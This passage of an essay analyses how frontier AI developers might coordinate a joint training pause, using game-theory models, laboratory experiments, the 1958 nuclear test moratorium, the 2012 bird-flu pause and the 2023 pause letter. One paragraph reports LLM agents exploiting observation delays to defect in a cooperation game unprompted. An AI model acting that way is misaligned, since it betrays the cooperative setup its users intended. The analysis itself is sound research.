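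Pan judges each arrangement by its worst equilibrium, a sensible test for a pause that has to work even when everyone is pessimistic. The two arrangements guarantee the same result if they have the same number of rounds and the parties are assigned to rounds in the best way. If each of five developers wants to pause only if all the others do, five rounds are enough to guarantee a joint pause. If four of them care only whether a leading developer pauses, and the leader wants all four to join it, two rounds are enough. The leader commits in the first round, knowing that the others will then want to follow.

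Because only the final choices affect the payoffs, all the rounds can take place before anybody stops training. Five developers could sign binding commitments one after another in February and all stop on 1 March. They would get the benefit of a visible order without the ten developer-months of exposure. *Asynchronicity and coordination in common and opposing interest games* (Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues, 2014) studies a related arrangement in which players prepare their actions and get random chances to revise them before a fixed deadline, when each player's latest choice takes effect. Preparing early carries no penalty in itself there, because nobody acts until the deadline.

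### Changing course only at certain moments

Developers may not move in a fixed order, and each might be able to reconsider its decision only when a training run ends, a board meets or a contract for computing power comes up for renewal. Between these occasions, the danger of further training and the commercial cost of pausing may both change.

*Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings* (Frankel and Pauzner, 2000) gives the standard model of this situation. A very large number of workers choose between manufacturing, which pays better the more people work in it, and cottage production, which pays a fixed amount. Each worker can change sector only at random moments. The relative pay of the two sectors also depends on unpredictably drifting outside conditions, such as the price of oil.

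In terms of a pause, let n be the share of developers that are currently pausing and let z measure how favourable conditions are to pausing. The gain from pausing instead of racing at any moment, g(z, n), rises with both. Chances to reconsider arrive at an average rate of δ for each developer. If δ is 2 a year, a developer gets a chance every six months on average, though there is a 37 per cent probability that it will get none in the next six months. When a chance comes, the developer estimates

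V = E[∫ e^(−(ρ + δ)t) g(zₜ, nₜ) dt],

with t running from now onwards. This is the gain it expects from pausing, added up over future moments. It discounts each moment at the rate ρ because later gains are worth less to it, and at the rate δ because it may have had another chance to choose by then. It pauses if V is positive and races if V is negative. Guimaraes, Machado and Pereira (2020), in *Dynamic coordination with timing frictions*, write the model in this general form.

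If conditions never change, expectations can decide the outcome. Suppose that the gain from pausing is 4n − c a month, where n is the share of developers pausing and c is a cost that falls as the danger of training rises. Suppose also that half the developers are pausing and that ρ is small enough to ignore. If everyone who gets a chance to choose from now on pauses, the share pausing will average 75 per cent until the next chance of a developer deciding now, so pausing is worthwhile for that developer if c is below 3. If everyone races instead, the share will average 25 per cent, and pausing is worthwhile only if c is below 1. When c is between 1 and 3, either expectation is self-fulfilling.

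Frankel and Pauzner show that unpredictable changes in conditions remove this ambiguity. When c is below 1, a developer pauses even if it expects everyone after it to race. If c is 1.05 and drifts from day to day, it may well fall below 1 before the developer's next chance to choose, and any rivals that choose while it is below 1 will pause. The worst outcome the developer can expect is therefore better than everyone after it racing, so it pauses at 1.05 too. Its rivals can work this out, which makes pausing safe at a slightly higher c, and the argument repeats from there. The same reasoning works downwards from 3, above which a developer races whatever it expects. Frankel and Pauzner prove that the two arguments meet at a single dividing line, and every developer that gets a chance to choose pauses on one side of it and races on the other.

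Where the line falls depends on how many developers are already pausing. In the example, developers will accept a higher cost of pausing when 80 per cent have stopped than when only 20 per cent have. Early movers can therefore lead the rest to pause. Everyone can also end up racing, since the theorem guarantees a single predictable outcome but not a good one. Frankel and Pauzner's proof does not show how to calculate where the line falls. They could calculate it only when either the random changes or the delays between choices are very small.

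Taken literally, the model implies that a public call for a slowdown would matter only if it made racing less rewarding or led some developers to stop, because news that does not affect anybody's payoff cannot change what people do. This contrasts with the argument that a published date can work just by making a plan common knowledge. But the result depends on conditions that frontier developers only partly meet. The model assumes a population so large that no member can influence it, whereas one large developer's decision can change what four others do. It assumes that members get chances to reconsider at independent times, while real companies may all call board meetings in response to the same incident. It also requires that conditions could eventually become either bad enough for a company to pause alone or good enough for it to race even if everyone else had paused.

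Guimaraes and colleagues list compliance with rules among the model's applications. Firms decide at random moments whether to change procedures that evade tax, and evasion is more attractive when many others evade. They also show that slow movement isn't always a coordination failure. In their model of competing networks, people switch too soon. Those who seem stuck on a low-quality network may be right to stay, because the group would lose more by moving than it would later gain.

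Developers also differ in what they stand to lose from a pause. Guimaraes and Pereira (2017), in *Dynamic coordination among heterogeneous agents*, allow for different payoffs and still find a single equilibrium. In it, each type of player has its own line dividing the conditions under which it chooses one action from those under which it chooses the other, and these lines only partly coincide. A company planning a share offering and one that isn't might therefore both stop under some conditions, even though the first has more to lose, while under others only one of them would stop.

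### Waiting to see who moves

A developer's decision to wait can also give its rivals information. *Coordination via Delay* (Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger, 2020) studies games in which players can take a safe action immediately or wait and choose later between the safe action and one that is better for everybody if all take it. In the pause game, racing is the safe action. If a developer could start a new training run today but holds off, its rivals may infer that it intends to pause, because otherwise it would have had little reason to pass up the safe action today. The inference is much weaker if the developer was waiting for new chips to arrive.

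A developer may also wait because it doesn't know whether a joint effort is worthwhile. Economists model this with global games, in which each player gets its own imprecise signal about conditions that affect everyone. Amil Dasgupta's 2007 model was among the first to add an option to delay. Players can act early on their own signal, or accept a penalty to wait and learn from what others do. Dasgupta asked whether this learning makes players more likely to coordinate on a risky action. According to *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games* (Park, Touri and Vasconcelos, 2026), his analysis relies on the errors in the signals becoming vanishingly small.

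Park and colleagues allow larger errors. Their players face a joint task of unknown difficulty and can join in either of two stages. A player that joins in the first stage earns the share of players that eventually join, minus the task's difficulty. A player that waits sees how many joined in the first stage, but if it then joins, it earns only a fraction γ of what a first-stage joiner earns. A player that never joins earns nothing.

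If the difficulty is 0.6, γ is 0.8 and everyone eventually joins, early joiners earn 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and those who waited earn 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If the difficulty is 1.2, the task is not worth doing even if everyone joins. If a tenth of the players misread their signals and join early, each of them earns 0.1 − 1.2 = −1.1, while those who waited stay out and lose nothing. Waiting therefore reduces the gain by a fifth when the task is worthwhile, but protects against a large loss when it isn't.

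With a very large population, everyone who waited can work out the exact difficulty from the number of early joiners, and they all join if it is below 1 and all stay out if it is above 1. In the first stage, players join if their signal of the difficulty is below some cut-off. Park and colleagues prove that there is only one cut-off if the variance of the errors is less than 2π, about six times the variance of the difficulty. The cut-off falls as γ rises, so fewer players join early when late joiners lose less.

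The option to wait can make the group better or worse off. It helps at any level of signal error if γ is low enough, and at any γ below 1 if the errors are small enough. Outside those ranges it can hurt, because too many players wait and earn the reduced payoff. In a finite population with a low enough γ, the option also increases the number who join at the first stage, since early joiners know that others can still follow. For a pause, this would favour rules that let latecomers join but give them noticeably less than early joiners.

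Park and colleagues make one large assumption in favour of waiting. If the difficulty is 0.6 and 20 per cent of players have joined, the other 80 per cent gain if they all follow, but one that follows alone loses. The model assumes that they all follow. Developers waiting to join a pause would have to coordinate this themselves. They could also infer much less from the number of early joiners than players in the model, who can infer the exact difficulty only because the population is infinitely large. If one of five developers stops, the other four cannot tell from that alone whether it has found a serious danger or misread its own tests.

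## Hidden order of moves and slow detection of cheating

Having developers decide one after another helps a joint pause only if each can see what the earlier ones did. Once a pause is under way, they may no longer be able to see this. A developer that begins to doubt the pause cannot tell whether its rivals began to doubt it a month ago or still trust it. A rival that secretly restarts training may gain a lead of several weeks before anyone finds out.

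### Traders who do not know their place in the queue

The best-known model of a hidden order of moves is about the stock market. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, explain how a price bubble can last even though professional traders know that shares are overpriced and could together bring the price down. No single trader is big enough to do this. The bubble bursts only when enough of them have sold, and until then everyone who holds on keeps earning. The best time to sell is just before the crash, but nobody knows how many others are about to sell. The model has these variables:

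- t₀ is the random date on which the price first exceeds what the shares are worth, and λ is the rate at which that date tends to arrive.
- η is the time the news takes to spread. Traders notice the bubble one after another, at an even rate, between t₀ and t₀ + η.
- κ is the share of traders who must sell to burst the bubble.
- g is the growth rate of the price during the bubble, and r is the lower rate that money earns elsewhere.
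- β is the size of the bubble as a fraction of the price. It grows over time, and anyone still holding shares at the crash loses this fraction.

Suppose the news takes 12 months to reach all traders, half of them must sell to cause a crash, and holding shares earns 5 per cent a month more than selling them. If every trader sells a fixed time after noticing the bubble, the crash comes when those who noticed in the sixth month sell. A trader who is due to sell while the bubble is still there must be among the first half to notice, but could be anywhere in that half. If every position is equally likely, which is nearly true when λ is small, the chance of a crash in the next month is about one in six.

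Waiting another month therefore earns an extra 5 per cent but carries a one-in-six risk of losing β. It is worthwhile until β reaches 30 per cent. If the true worth of the shares grows at rate r after t₀, the bubble takes about 7.1 months to get that big. Half the traders know about it after six months, so each trader waits about 1.1 months between noticing the bubble and selling. The exact size at which the bubble bursts is

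β* = (g − r)(1 − e^(−ληκ))/λ,

which is close to (g − r)ηκ when λ is small.

Traders wait much longer to sell when news of the bubble spreads more slowly. If the news takes 24 months to reach everyone, the monthly risk of a crash falls to one in 12. Traders then wait to sell until the bubble makes up 60 per cent of the price, about 18 months after it began, and each waits more than six months after noticing it. If the news is slow enough, they never burst the bubble, and it lasts until something else ends it. If they all notice the bubble at once, each wants to sell just before the others, and it bursts immediately.

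A date that everyone knows in advance does not help the traders act together. Abreu and Brunnermeier use the example of Friday 13 April 2001. If all the traders who knew about the bubble planned to sell that day, there would be too many sellers for all of them to get the high price, so each would rather sell on Thursday. In equilibrium they ignore the date and sell a fixed time after noticing the bubble.

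An unexpected event can have more effect, even if it reveals nothing about what the shares are worth, because traders may treat it as a signal to sell together. If too few traders have noticed the bubble by then, the bubble survives. The sellers then learn that it is younger than they feared and buy their shares back, which strengthens the bubble for a while. There is also an equilibrium in which traders ignore every such event.

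### Why the model fits leaving a pause better than entering one

The AI race would resemble the bubble if developers noticed the danger one after another and each kept training because it thought it was early in the queue, but the payoffs differ. Traders are afraid of moving too late, since one who sells well before the crash still makes some profit. Developers are afraid of moving too early, because one that stops training long before its rivals bears most of the loss, as the example of staggered stops showed.

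The model better describes leaving a pause. The pause is the bubble, since it benefits everyone while it lasts and collapses once enough developers have left. Any still pausing when it collapses fall behind. Suppose word spreads that the pause is likely to fail because a company outside it is catching up. Each developer that hears this would like to restart shortly before the others do. According to the model, it would keep pausing for some time first, and would wait longer if the word spread more slowly. An unexpected incident could make several developers leave at once, whereas an agreed date for leaving would tempt each to leave a little earlier.

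This applies only if staying in the pause is worth more than racing alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth more, so a developer whose departure would go unnoticed has no reason to wait. The model also assumes so many traders that no single sale matters, whereas one departure among five developers could end the pause.

### Clock games in the laboratory

Brunnermeier and Morgan (2010), in *Clock games*, adapted the model to small groups and tested it on 192 students at the University of California, Berkeley, in 16 sessions of 12. Most sessions lasted 45 rounds, and a computer sorted the students into two new groups of six for every round. Each student had an asset to sell, and its price rose by 2 per cent about every half a second. At a random moment its true value stopped rising while the price continued upwards. The students received a message about this at different times.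 The first three in a group to sell got the price when they sold, and the other three got only the true value.

In six sessions, the messages arrived over a span of 90 periods and students could not see each other's sales. In another six, the span was shortened to 50 periods. In the remaining four, the span was again 90 periods, but the computer announced every sale. In trial runs, students listened for other people's mouse clicks to detect sales, so the researchers had them sell by moving the pointer onto a box instead of clicking.

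In theory, when sales are hidden, every player waits a fixed time after the message and then sells. When sales are visible, the players wait for the first sale and then all sell immediately, because that sale makes it common knowledge that the price is above the true value. The table gives the predicted results and the averages from round 21 onwards, in periods.

| | Hidden sales, 90-period span | Hidden sales, 50-period span | Visible sales, 90-period span |
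|---|---|---|---|
| True value stops rising to third sale | predicted 62, measured 43 | predicted 26, measured 26 | predicted 28, measured 32 |
| First seller's wait after the message | predicted 23, measured 7 | predicted 5, measured 4 | predicted 14, measured 7 |
| First sale to second sale | predicted 13, measured 23 | predicted 7, measured 19 | predicted 1, measured 4 |
| Second sale to third sale | predicted 13, measured 15 | predicted 7, measured 9 | predicted 1, measured 2 |

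The measured waits are too low because they leave out students who had not sold when the round ended. Correcting for this, Brunnermeier and Morgan estimated that when sales were hidden, students waited an average of 17 periods with the longer span and 11 with the shorter one. Slower news made people wait longer, as the theory predicts.

Making sales visible had no clear effect on how long the first seller waited, but the others followed much faster. The second sale came about 2 seconds after the first, compared with about 12 seconds when sales were hidden. If developers behaved similarly in a failing pause, making departures visible would not delay the first one, and the rest would soon follow.

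Many students sold too early. In more than a tenth of the rounds with a 90-period span, three students sold before the true value had stopped rising, which should never happen in theory. Students also waited less after the message when the true value had risen for longer, perhaps because they wanted to secure a price they were happy with. A developer might similarly leave a pause just because it had lasted a long time.

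Kang and Camerer (2018), in *Measured Anxiety Affects Choices in Experimental "Clock" Games*, used skin conductance to measure players' anxiety in the same kind of game. Players waited less when they decided during the game than when they committed to a selling decision beforehand, and shorter waits were associated with anxiety. This is weak evidence about companies, but it favours having developers commit to the length of a pause in advance over letting them reconsider every week.

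### How long cheating goes unnoticed

In the clock games, the players expect the asset's price to collapse eventually. But a joint pause could last its full term if nobody broke it, so quick reactions can also protect it. How well they protect it depends on the detection lag, the time between a developer's action and when the others learn of it.

Suppose a six-week pause is worth 1 unit a week to each developer. A developer that secretly trains gains an extra 1.5 units a week until the others find out. The others then restart training too, and the cheater loses the value of the pause for the remaining weeks. If detection takes L weeks, a developer that cheats from the first day gains 1.5L and loses 6 − L.

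With a lag of two weeks, the developer gains 3 and loses 4, so it does better to keep to the pause. With a lag of five weeks, it gains 7.5 and loses 1. The gain and loss are equal at 2.4 weeks, or about 17 days. The lag also has to include the time the others need to respond. If they find out after two weeks but cannot restart for another three, the result is the same as if they had taken five weeks to find out.

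A lag of two weeks deters cheating only in the first week. A developer that begins to cheat with four weeks left still gains 3, but now loses only 2. Because the end date is known, developers could expect cheating near the end and respond by cheating earlier, until the pause collapses.

A penalty that applies even after the pause is over would solve this. With a two-week lag, a developer can never gain more than 3 from secret training, so a penalty of 3 removes the profit from cheating at any point. Developers could instead keep postponing the end date so that more than five weeks always remain. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers proved in 2014 that cooperation is possible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma even when players see each other's moves late. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) describes the result as showing that players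 can cooperate by waiting long enough before they respond.

In practice, the detection lag is likely to be uncertain. Suppose secret training has a 50 per cent chance of being discovered each week. Over the six weeks, a developer that cheats from the start gains about 3.0 on average and loses about 4.0. If the weekly chance is 20 per cent, it gains 5.5 and loses 2.3. Cheating stops producing a net gain when the weekly chance of discovery reaches about 40 per cent.

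A cheat can also choose where to train. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the weakest check's chance of catching it, because a rational violator will go where it is least likely to get caught. If inspectors each week have a 60 per cent chance of discovering training in a company's own data centres but only a 20 per cent chance of discovering it on rented machines, the company will rent machines and can expect to benefit.

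The longest acceptable delay in detecting cheating may also shrink during a long pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this for two countries rather than companies. In its main example, the time a country has to answer a secret advance by the other falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to 5.74 months after two years. Inspectors who need eight months to discover a violation would be fast enough at first but would become too slow before the end of the second year.

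### Experiments on reaction speed

Faster reactions greatly increased cooperation in a laboratory prisoner's dilemma. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, paired students for 60 seconds at a time and varied only how often they could change their choice. Each student earned points at a rate of 10 if both cooperated, 4 or 8 if both defected, 14 or 18 for defecting alone, and 0 for cooperating alone. The table gives the share of time that the median pair spent cooperating, once the students had some practice.

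| Payoffs (defecting alone, both defecting) | Change at any time | Eight chances to change | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18, 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14, 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18, 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All four combined | 89% | 25% | 0% |

When students could change their moves at any time, they typically responded to a defection in 0.6 seconds, about 1 per cent of the period. Most pairs cooperated until the last few seconds. Earlier defections seldom lasted. In 82 per cent of those that came more than ten seconds before the end, the defector went back to cooperating without waiting for the other student to do so.

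Cooperation survived here too, although in theory the known end of the period should have unravelled it. Friedman and Oprea explain this by comparing two mistakes. With payoffs of 18 and 4, a student who keeps cooperating for too long loses at most 12 points times the share of the period it takes to react. That is 0.12 points if reacting takes 1 per cent of the period and 1.5 if it takes an eighth, compared with the 10 points for cooperating throughout. A student who defects much too early loses several seconds or more of cooperation. Cooperating to the end is therefore nearly optimal when reactions are fast, whatever the other student plans to do.

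From this they derived a formula for the share of time the median pair would cooperate,

1 − √2·xτ/(10 − y),

where x is the payoff for defecting alone, y the payoff when both defect and τ the reaction time. It relies on strong assumptions, including that everyone starts by cooperating and tolerates small losses. For payoffs of 18 and 4 and a reaction time of an eighth, it predicts 47 per cent, close to the 50 per cent they measured.

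They then tested the formula with two to 60 chances to change, again with payoffs of 18 and 4. With 60, the students cooperated almost as much as when they could change at any time. With two or four, cooperation never got started. With four chances, the lag is a quarter of the period, or ten and a half days in a six-week pause. This suggests that a two-week lag could be too long for a six-week pause, even though cheating on the first day would not be worthwhile. The comparison is loose, because the payoffs are different and the students were playing for about 17 dollars.

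Nishimoto and colleagues ran a similar game with AI agents, pairing copies of the same language model for 60 seconds. The agents cooperated less when each saw the other's moves 5 or 10 seconds late, and some took advantage of the delay although their instructions did not suggest it. With delays of 15 or 20 seconds, cooperation partly recovered, apparently because slow retaliation led to fewer rounds of revenge. The experiment had only ten trials for each delay and gave the agents very agreeable personalities. Because it tested software agents rather than companies, it is weak evidence of how frontier developers would respond to discovering cheating late.

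## Two joint pauses outside AI: nuclear tests in 1958 and bird-flu research in 2012

Players in the laboratory games could answer a defection within seconds, but governments and companies need weeks or months. No frontier developers have paused together, so evidence of how real rivals behave around a shared date has to come from other fields. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years from November 1958. In January 2012, the leading bird-flu laboratories stopped one kind of experiment for a year.

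### How the nuclear powers arrived at a date

The Soviet Union stopped testing first. According to a history republished by the human rights group ICAAD, it announced a halt on 31 March 1958 and called on the other nuclear powers to follow, only days after finishing its most extensive series up to then. President Dwight Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, called this peculiar, since the Soviet leader also reserved the right to test again if the Americans went ahead with a series they had announced long before. The Americans went ahead and carried out 35 tests in the Pacific between April and August. A country gives up little by stopping just after it finishes a test programme, and a rival about to begin its own has little reason to follow.

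Britain did not want to consider stopping nuclear tests until its own weapons were good enough. The United States therefore changed its law in mid-1958 so it could share more weapons information with Britain, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, an overview of official documents from the period. In effect, this made up for what Britain would have lost by stopping.

That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded on 21 August that policing a test ban was technically possible. Eisenhower made his offer the next day in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958). The United States would stop testing for one year from the start of talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing, and US negotiators would be ready by 31 October. The United States would renew the halt a year at a time if inspections were working and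 wider disarmament talks were making progress. The State Department's *Draft Presidential Statement* had set a fixed start date of 1 October.

On 29 August, Nikita Khrushchev accepted 31 October, but only as the date for talks to begin, according to another document republished by ICAAD. The Soviet Union never promised to stop testing on 31 October. The three governments signed nothing, and each decided on its own to stop.

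### The rush before 31 October

Six days after making the offer, Eisenhower approved an accelerated series of tests in Nevada, to be completed before the pause. *Operation HARDTACK II* (Ponton, Rohrer and colleagues, 1982), a history written for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, describes how the plan grew from 14 shots to 32, with six more added later. Crews fired 37 of the 38 devices in seven weeks, including seven on the last two days. The remaining device was ready for 31 October, but crews disarmed it after midnight because the blast would have damaged a nearby town. Twenty-nine of the 37 shots took place in October, after the start date in the earlier draft.

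The Soviet figures below come from a copy of the official Russian list on the website Nuclear Weapon Archive.

| | Last tests before the date | Tests just after it | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37, from 12 September to 30 October | none | 15 September 1961 |
| Soviet Union | 19, from 30 September to 25 October | 2, on 1 and 3 November | 1 September 1961 |
| Britain | 4, the last on 23 September | none | 1962, jointly with the United States |

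The United States conducted more tests in the rush than the Soviet Union, 37 to 19, but the Soviet tests released far more energy in total. Eighteen of the American shots were safety experiments, which checked that a damaged weapon would not produce a nuclear explosion. The largest American shot had a yield of 22 kilotons, equivalent to 22,000 tons of TNT. The Soviet tests together released about 12.8 megatons, or 12.8 million tons, and six of them were of a megaton or more.

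The date clearly caused much of the American rush, since the planned series more than doubled after the offer and officials wanted it finished in time. British planners had also hurried because they thought a ban might come as early as September 1958, according to McDade (2021), in *The Medieval Dragon has Breathed across the Surface of the Earth*. The Soviet motive is less certain. According to Time's *The Atom*, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations said his country would keep testing until it had roughly matched the American and British total for 1958. That was a reason to test regardless of the date, but the Soviet Union had carried out only two tests in the same four weeks of 1957.

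Ten weeks' notice gave the governments time to prepare for talks, but also to carry out more nuclear tests before the pause. AI developers given the same notice of a pause in pretraining could likewise bring forward their largest runs. An agreement could reduce this problem by also limiting the runs that developers start during the notice period.

### What each side could detect

The shared date made it easy to see who had stopped. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), issued on 7 November, Eisenhower reported that the United States and Britain had suspended testing but the Soviet Union had not. He said this freed him from his offer to suspend tests, but that he would keep to it for the time being. The Soviet Union had in fact carried out its last test four days earlier, and an immediate American return to testing would have ended the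 pause in its first week.

Those two tests were in the air, where explosions were hard to hide. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) notes that debris from a Soviet air test in 1955 had reached Japan. Underground explosions were much harder to detect. The Geneva scientists had believed that a network of monitoring stations would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of detecting an underground explosion of 5 kilotons or more. According to the State Department, data from the hurried Nevada tests showed that this threshold should have been 20 kilotons. The rush to test before the pause thus weakened the case that compliance with it could be verified.

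Eleven of the 19 American weapons tests that autumn had yields below one kiloton. A country could probably have repeated many of them underground without the others being sure, especially since nobody built the planned network. The Americans wanted inspectors on the ground, and the Soviet Union refused. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) attributes the refusal to Soviet fear that spies would discover the country had exaggerated its arsenal.

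The official test lists that both countries later published contain no tests from 1959 or 1960. If the lists are complete, both governments refrained even from tests they had a fair chance of hiding. But the Russian list leaves out experiments designed to yield less than a ton, so very small ones could have taken place.

Neither side had promised to stop preparing for more tests. Eisenhower said publicly that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. From December 1958, American staff studied how to carry out tests from ships on the open sea, according to a document republished by ICAAD. Khalturin and colleagues report that during the pause the Soviet Union built a new test area in the Arctic for bombs of around 100 megatons.

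### Holding without a date, and then breaking

The one-year pause in nuclear tests had a known end, which gave people a reason to distrust it from the start. On 4 November 1958, a member of the British Parliament urged the prime minister to offer three or four years instead, to avoid the suspicion that a one-year pause attracted, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1958). Time reported that the following year Eisenhower overruled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission and extended the American pause by two months, to 31 December 1959.

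Eisenhower did not extend the moratorium again. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he said that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would announce any resumption in advance.

The pause nevertheless lasted another 20 months, longer than it had under the American promise. This was probably because neither side wanted to be blamed for testing first, and having a date cannot explain it. Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had both thought that public opinion demanded a halt, and Britain was pressing for a treaty. The Soviet government had also promised in August 1959 not to test unless the Western powers did. These pressures, which did not depend on a date, made it less attractive to be the only side testing.

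France did not join the pause. It exploded its first nuclear device in the Sahara on 13 February 1960 and carried out three more tests by April 1961. Neither superpower resumed at once, probably because France was so far behind them. This is some evidence against the pause game's strict assumption that one racing party ruins a pause for everybody. But France was an ally of the United States and Britain, and the Soviet Union later cited the French tests as one reason for its own.

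Meanwhile, the talks were failing. Early in 1960, the two sides came close to a ban on all explosions strong enough for instruments to detect reliably, but could not agree on what to do about smaller ones. On 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane over its territory, which made agreement even harder. By the summer of 1961, the two powers were in a crisis over Berlin.

On 31 August 1961, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb the next day. It carried out 59 tests by 4 November, including the largest explosion in history, officially 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September but carried out only ten tests in all of 1961, according to the Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015).

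The Soviet government announced its decision, so the detection lag was practically zero. The United States was at a disadvantage because it needed time to respond. A party that prepares during a pause can gain a lead by leaving openly, even if its rivals find out the same day. A rule against secret training would not prevent this if an AI developer spent the pause assembling chips and data for a run that could start the day after it left.

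### The bird-flu pause of 2012

In 2011, two rival groups altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier led one group, in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, in Wisconsin and Tokyo. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Critics feared that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory, or that someone could use the published methods to make one. In December, an American government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details.

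On 20 January 2012, both journals published a letter in which 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause. It covered research likely to make H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. Researchers could still study how easily natural H5N1 viruses spread. The signatories wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments review their rules.

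The pause took effect when the letter appeared, so the announcement gave no one time to rush through more experiments. The signatories could do this because they were few, knew each other and had settled the text privately. But the two leading groups had already completed their main experiments and written them up, so, like the Soviet Union in March 1958, they gave up relatively little by stopping.

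The pause was set to last 60 days from 20 January, but by 20 March governments had not settled the questions it was meant to give them time for. A World Health Organization meeting in February had recommended extending it. The advisory board reversed its advice at the end of March, and both papers were published by the end of June. The pause continued because some governments, including that of the United States, had still not decided which safety precautions to require or which experiments to fund. In practice, the researchers had made the end of the pause depend on governments finishing their reviews rather than on a date.

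This trigger was met at different times in different countries. On 23 January 2013, 40 researchers declared the pause over in a second letter, but only for countries that had settled their rules. They asked laboratories in the United States, and those abroad with American funding, to keep waiting. The American health department published its funding rules the following month. Although the laboratories had paused together, those outside the United States without American funding could therefore restart first.

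No signatory is known to have broken the pause, although nobody inspected the laboratories. It probably held for ten months past its 60-day limit because the researchers depended on others. Both leading groups received money from the US National Institutes of Health, and they needed approved high-security laboratories and journals willing to publish them. A scientist who secretly did the experiment would have gained little without publishing it, and publishing could have exposed the breach. The case is weaker evidence of what happens when interests change, because the researchers wanted to resume all along and governments eventually let them.

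### Why AI developers would find it harder

An AI training run leaves much less evidence than a nuclear explosion in the air, which other countries can detect from far away. A large data centre uses a great deal of electricity whether it is training a model or serving customers, so an outsider cannot easily tell which it is doing. In this respect, AI training is more like a small underground test, which neither side could reliably detect. A company also has less need than a scientist to publish. It can use a secretly trained model internally for months, and its rivals may see only that its products are improving faster than expected.

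The commercial stakes also differ. Governments did not sell nuclear tests, and the flu researchers risked delays to papers and grants rather than most of their income. Frontier AI developers sell access to their models, so a pause in releases would almost immediately reduce the sales they expect from new ones. A pause in pretraining would let them keep selling existing models, but it would cost them more as those models aged. The longer a pause lasted, the more each company could gain by resuming before its rivals.

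## One date for all: the 2023 pause letter and the Seoul commitments

The first prominent call for frontier developers to pause together came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model available. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading developer paused. Fourteen months later, in connection with a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by a shared deadline, and most of them published something by then.

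### A call with no accepted parties

The institute wanted the pause to last at least six months, to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". Laboratories were to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. If they could not arrange the pause quickly, governments were to impose one. The pause covered only one activity, and the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other research could continue, as could the use of systems already on the market.

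OpenAI had recently written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. The institute quoted this and replied that the point had come, in effect proposing a date for limits that OpenAI had accepted only in principle.

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed, and the total eventually reached 31,810. The signatories acted as individuals, and very few could have stopped a large training run. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune published its report, and none of the leading developers agreed to pause in the months that followed. By contrast, the heads of both leading groups signed the flu researchers'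 letter of 2012, promising to stop their own work.

### What developers did in the six months

The six months, counted from the letter's date of 22 March, ended on 22 September 2023. Google released PaLM 2 in May, and Anthropic and Meta released Claude 2 and Llama 2 in July. Few people considered any of these more capable than GPT-4, so the proposed pause would not have covered them. Gemini, Google's planned rival to GPT-4, conflicted most clearly with the pause. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini and released the first versions in December. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI developer, xAI, in July.

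OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. So for at least part of the period, the leading developer was not doing the main thing the letter asked it to stop. But nobody could check Altman's statement, and OpenAI had not promised to hold off until September. Google could not treat the delay as half of a joint pause, because OpenAI was free to start a training run the next day.

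The letter also left the line between permitted and forbidden training unclear. A developer cannot measure how powerful a model is before training it. The usual substitute is the model's size or the computing power used to train it, and the institute's explanation referred to models "larger" than GPT-4. OpenAI had kept both figures secret, so Google could not have known for certain whether a planned run was over the limit.

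The line also affected developers differently. OpenAI would have had to stop advancing, while a company a year behind could have kept training until it caught up. OpenAI would therefore have given up its lead even if everyone complied.

### Timing or incentives

The letter gave the pause a start and a minimum length, but it had no list of companies that had accepted it, no confirmations and no end date. These gaps would have been enough to make it fail even if every developer had wanted a joint pause. Suppose five leading developers faced the payoffs of the first pause game, in which each must be two-thirds sure that all the others will pause before it will pause too. If each thought every rival had an even chance of pausing, it would put the chance of all four pausing at about 6 per cent. The expected payoff would then be 0.25 for pausing and about 2.06 for racing, so all five would race.

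The lack of a pause therefore doesn't show what the developers wanted, but their behaviour afterwards is more informative. If missing confirmations had been the only obstacle, any of them could have offered to stop on a set date provided that named rivals did too. That offer would have carried very little risk, but no leading developer is known to have made one in 2023. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, which is an objection to its content.

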